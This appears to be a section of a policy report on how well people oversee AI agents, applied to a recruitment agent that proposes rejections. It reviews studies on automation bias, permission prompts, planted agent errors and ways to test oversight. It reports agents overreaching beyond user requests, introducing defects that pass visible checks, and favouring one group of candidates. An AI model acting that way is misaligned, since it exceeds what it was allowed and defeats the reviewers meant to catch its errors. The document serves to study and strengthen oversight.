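Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger reliance on AI. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 screening tasks. In each task, they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. In some tasks, a simulated AI favoured white candidates or candidates from another group. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. With biased AI, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

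Differences in the candidates and the stakes may help explain why the two experiments had different results. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made the qualified candidates about equally good, so participants had little reason to resist the AI's suggestion and lost nothing by accepting it. In the Commission's experiment, the applicants differed visibly and a bad choice cost money. Recruiters will probably do better than the 90% figure suggests when an applicant clearly meets the criteria. Borderline applicants are a greater worry, because a recruiter can justify either decision and is unlikely to notice that the agent always leans the same way.

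Participants' motivation also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts working on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result. This is moderately encouraging for an employer whose overseers are experienced recruiters with enough time.

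### Training, explanations and effort

Training may reduce automation bias but can leave people reluctant to follow correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Members of the public switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9%. But the cadets were reluctant to follow the AI when it was right. The two groups differ in more than training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

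In the résumé experiment, taking an implicit association test first made participants 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job. The test measures unconscious associations by how quickly people sort words or pictures.

Explanations have a weaker record. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after they had the algorithm explained to them and practised for several rounds. According to the literature summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make the output easy to check. "Little recent experience" is therefore a poor explanation for rejecting a job applicant unless the screen also shows the CV dates that led to the rejection.

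The same summary reports that people rely less on AI if they decide before seeing its recommendation. This is hard to arrange for the recruitment agent, because a recruiter who receives a list of proposed rejections already knows what the agent recommends. The employer could mix in 30 applications a day that the agent proposes to accept, and hide the proposals until the recruiter has decided. At four minutes each, the extra applications would take two hours a day.

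The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took even a little extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about extra work supports making it as easy to overrule the agent as to confirm its proposal.

### How users supervise agents at work

The best figures on agents in daily use come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have all actions approved automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

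Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption does not necessarily mean the user caught an error. In 32% of interruptions the user added missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

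The rise in automatic approval may also have less reassuring causes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners' permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

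Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

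Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in humans performing poorly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not hurt them. Still, low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

### Experiments with planted agent errors

Independent experiments found higher detection rates, though none high enough for an employer to rely on safely. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke a rule set by the user, often in a way that volunteers could detect only from earlier steps. In one scenario, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor but had filled it with invoice data that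 the user wanted to keep private.

Participants approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw a conventional prompt. They approved 32.5% when they saw a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when the same facts were organised around the consequence of the action. The difference between the log and the organised version could be due to chance. Participants also took longer when they had more information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the organised version.

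Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore learns little from asking recruiters whether they feel sure.

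Time was a better guide to success, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not. Skilled programmers also did better than beginners, while experience with AI agents made no difference. If this holds for recruitment, Berg should choose reviewers who know the jobs well over those who merely like using AI.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed openly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the open failure and the hidden defect. These samples are small, but they suggest that one alarming incident, such as the parental leave case, will not keep recruiters alert for months.

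*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses tasks closer to the recruitment agent's bookings. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar actions. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action separately, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence.

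Setting rules reduced the share of overreach that participants blocked by 20.1 percentage points, compared with approving every action. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. An employer that wants a firm cap of 100 invitations should therefore have the software refuse any more, instead of asking a busy recruiter to decide.

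A clearer display can also create false confidence. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. A new display helped them find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (77%, compared with 73% with the old display). When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. In an earlier study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's procedure looked reasonable.

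### How far coding results carry over to hiring

Much of this evidence concerns software, which is unusually easy to check. A developer can run the program, compare versions and often undo a change. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Relying on tests this way is risky, as the hidden defects show, but recruiters have no comparable test to confirm that an applicant deserved to be rejected.

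Anthropic cautions that the move from approving an agent's work to monitoring it may be slower, or look different, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Recruitment is such a field, and interrupting the agent also makes less sense there because it delivers a finished list of rejections. If experienced recruiters began to approve these lists automatically, nothing would replace their review.

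Recruiters have some advantages over people who oversee coding agents. A CV is much easier to read than an obscure computer command, and a recruiter who judges applicants for a living knows what a good applicant looks like. A recruitment plan should therefore not use the exact percentages from coding. The effects of repetition and misplaced confidence are more likely to apply to recruitment, because they do not depend on the code.

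### A formula for the errors that remain

A simple formula shows how these findings affect the choice between alerts and full review:

errors left = W(1 − c × s)

If W is the number of wrong decisions the agent proposes, c the share of them that reach a reviewer, and s the share of those that the reviewer corrects, then W × (1 − c × s) errors remain. For example, if alerts send recruiters half of the recruitment agent's 15 wrong rejections a day and recruiters correct 60% of those, 15 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 10.5 errors remain each day.

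If recruiters review everything and still correct 60% of the errors, only 6 remain. But if the extra work overloads them and they correct only 30%, 10.5 remain, the same as with the alerts, and the employer has paid for many more hours of review without preventing any more errors. Full review is better than these alerts only if recruiters correct more than 30% of the errors they see.

The halving is an assumption. Anthropic's testers declined by more than that over a session, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, describes mixed evidence on time pressure, with some studies finding that it increases reliance on automation and others that it reduces it. Overloaded reviewers may also use AI to do their reviewing. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to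 do the grading.

Alerts that flag only half of the errors cannot meet Berg's limit, which requires c × s to be at least 0.8. The next table is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that recruiters review every proposal and catch errors at the rates measured in the experiments.

| Measured result | Share of errors caught | Errors left out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 13.6% | 13.0 |
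| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 39% | 9.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45% | 8.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 76% | 3.6 |
| Berg's limit | 80% | 3.0 |

Even the best result falls short of the limit, and it comes from a test in which half of the requests were forbidden. By comparison, only 5% of the agent's proposed rejections are wrong, and rare errors are probably easier to overlook.

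The formula leaves out correct proposals that reviewers overrule. With organised evidence, participants in the experiment refused 17 of 120 harmless requests, or 14%. At that rate, recruiters would overrule about 40 of the agent's 285 correct rejections a day. Giving each of these applicants a 45-minute interview would take 30 extra hours a day. The value of s can also be lower for one group than the average. In the invented parental leave case, recruiters overruled only 8 of the 30 wrong rejections, or 27%.

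The employer can also reduce W by choosing a better agent. If the agent made 7.5 wrong proposals a day instead of 15, recruiters who catch 60% of them would miss 3 a day. Employers should therefore compare agents on how much review they need as well as on accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other needed review of 29.6%.

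### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of ways to assess oversight, from checking it against a list to measuring whether it works. A typical checklist item is whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much. An employer could tick this item after showing recruiters a single slide. The professionals in the Commission's experiment received a more specific warning, but it did not stop them from trusting the AI too much.

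In an empirical test, overseers supervise the system for a set time while the tester counts how many errors they notice and whether they intervene correctly. The test covers the whole arrangement, including the screen and the workload, so it can fail even if every recruiter has passed an individual exam. For the recruitment agent, it should have these features:

- The tester plants errors whose correct answer is known, including some that affect only one group of applicants.
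- Recruiters work through a normal day's load. Anthropic's results suggest that a test of half an hour would make them look better than they are.
- The employer fixes the pass marks beforehand, for example at least 80% of the planted errors caught and at most 10% of the correct proposals overruled.

Without a pass mark set in advance, a company can look at almost any result and explain why its oversight was the best possible.

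Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that human overseers should be used only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the given case. The article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. Article 14 does not expressly require such tests, though the draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias.

A sensible compromise is to use a checklist for facts, such as whether every recruiter has permission to pause the agent, and a test for performance. A checklist can't establish whether recruiters notice that the agent misjudges career breaks.

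### Why oversight is difficult to test

Good tests take a lot of time. Suppose the software company wants to know whether a new screen raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, it needs about 150 planted errors for each screen. If 20% of proposals contain an error, the recruiters must check 1,500 proposals, which takes 100 hours. At the real error rate of 5%, it would take 400 hours. Both figures are too low because results from the same recruiter are not independent. The company also needs someone who can design such a study. Even then, the result may not hold at an employer with different jobs and less experienced recruiters.

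Hiring decisions often have no known right answer. The tester could ask three experienced recruiters to judge each application separately and keep only the applications they agree on. But this removes the borderline cases, where reviewers may be most likely to go along with a biased agent, so the test becomes too easy. Fairness also has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so the employer has to choose one before planting errors.

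Reviewers will probably read more carefully if they know they are being tested. Anthropic avoided this by hiding which behaviour it was measuring, but it could plant only one command per person, so it needed more than a thousand people. An employer with four reviewers could instead add a few invented applicants to the daily list and tell the team that this happens from time to time. Wrongly confirming an invented applicant's rejection would hurt nobody, which largely removes AESIA's reason for keeping planted errors out of live operation. The invented applications must look real, though, and the employer should first agree on the procedure with staff representatives.

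### Green's argument that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green goes further and argues that these policies do harm because people cannot do what the policies expect of them. An authority can defend an algorithm that it could not otherwise justify by promising that a person will correct it. If the algorithm then fails, that person can take the blame, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An authority would first have to justify using the algorithm and show that its planned oversight works, and then submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

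The experiments support Green's doubts about human performance. The researchers who ran the résumé experiment also argue in a Brookings article that rules requiring a human in the loop are inadequate. The reassurance that Green worries about is common in recruitment. According to a survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they never reject applicants without human review. Applicants may find this comforting, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers catch.

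Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and people who took over from a self-driving car in time. These cases refute the claim that oversight always fails, but they do not show that it works when there are 300 rejections a day to review. The driving cases also differ because a driver can see the danger on the road without relying on information from the car.

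Weak oversight is better than none if the employer would use the agent anyway, since recruiters who catch 39% of the errors still save about 6 suitable applicants a day. But Green argues that the promise of oversight may be why the employer uses the agent at all. In that case, the agent should be compared with recruiters working without AI. If reviewers leave 9 of the agent's errors uncorrected each day, the agent helps if recruiters alone would wrongly reject 12 people a day, but makes things worse if they would reject only 5. Before buying an agent, the employer can estimate how many people recruiters would wrongly reject by having them judge a set of old applications without it.

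Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring agent must meet the requirements besides human oversight even if a recruiter approves the agent's decisions. However, the Act does not require the employer to prove beforehand that its reviewers catch errors.

Green wants evidence and democratic review before anyone uses such a system. Empirical tests would supply much of the evidence, but not the review. The employer also needs to act on the results. If Berg's team catches only half of the planted errors, and neither a better screen nor more time helps, the employer should stop using the agent for rejections, though it could still use the agent to book interviews.
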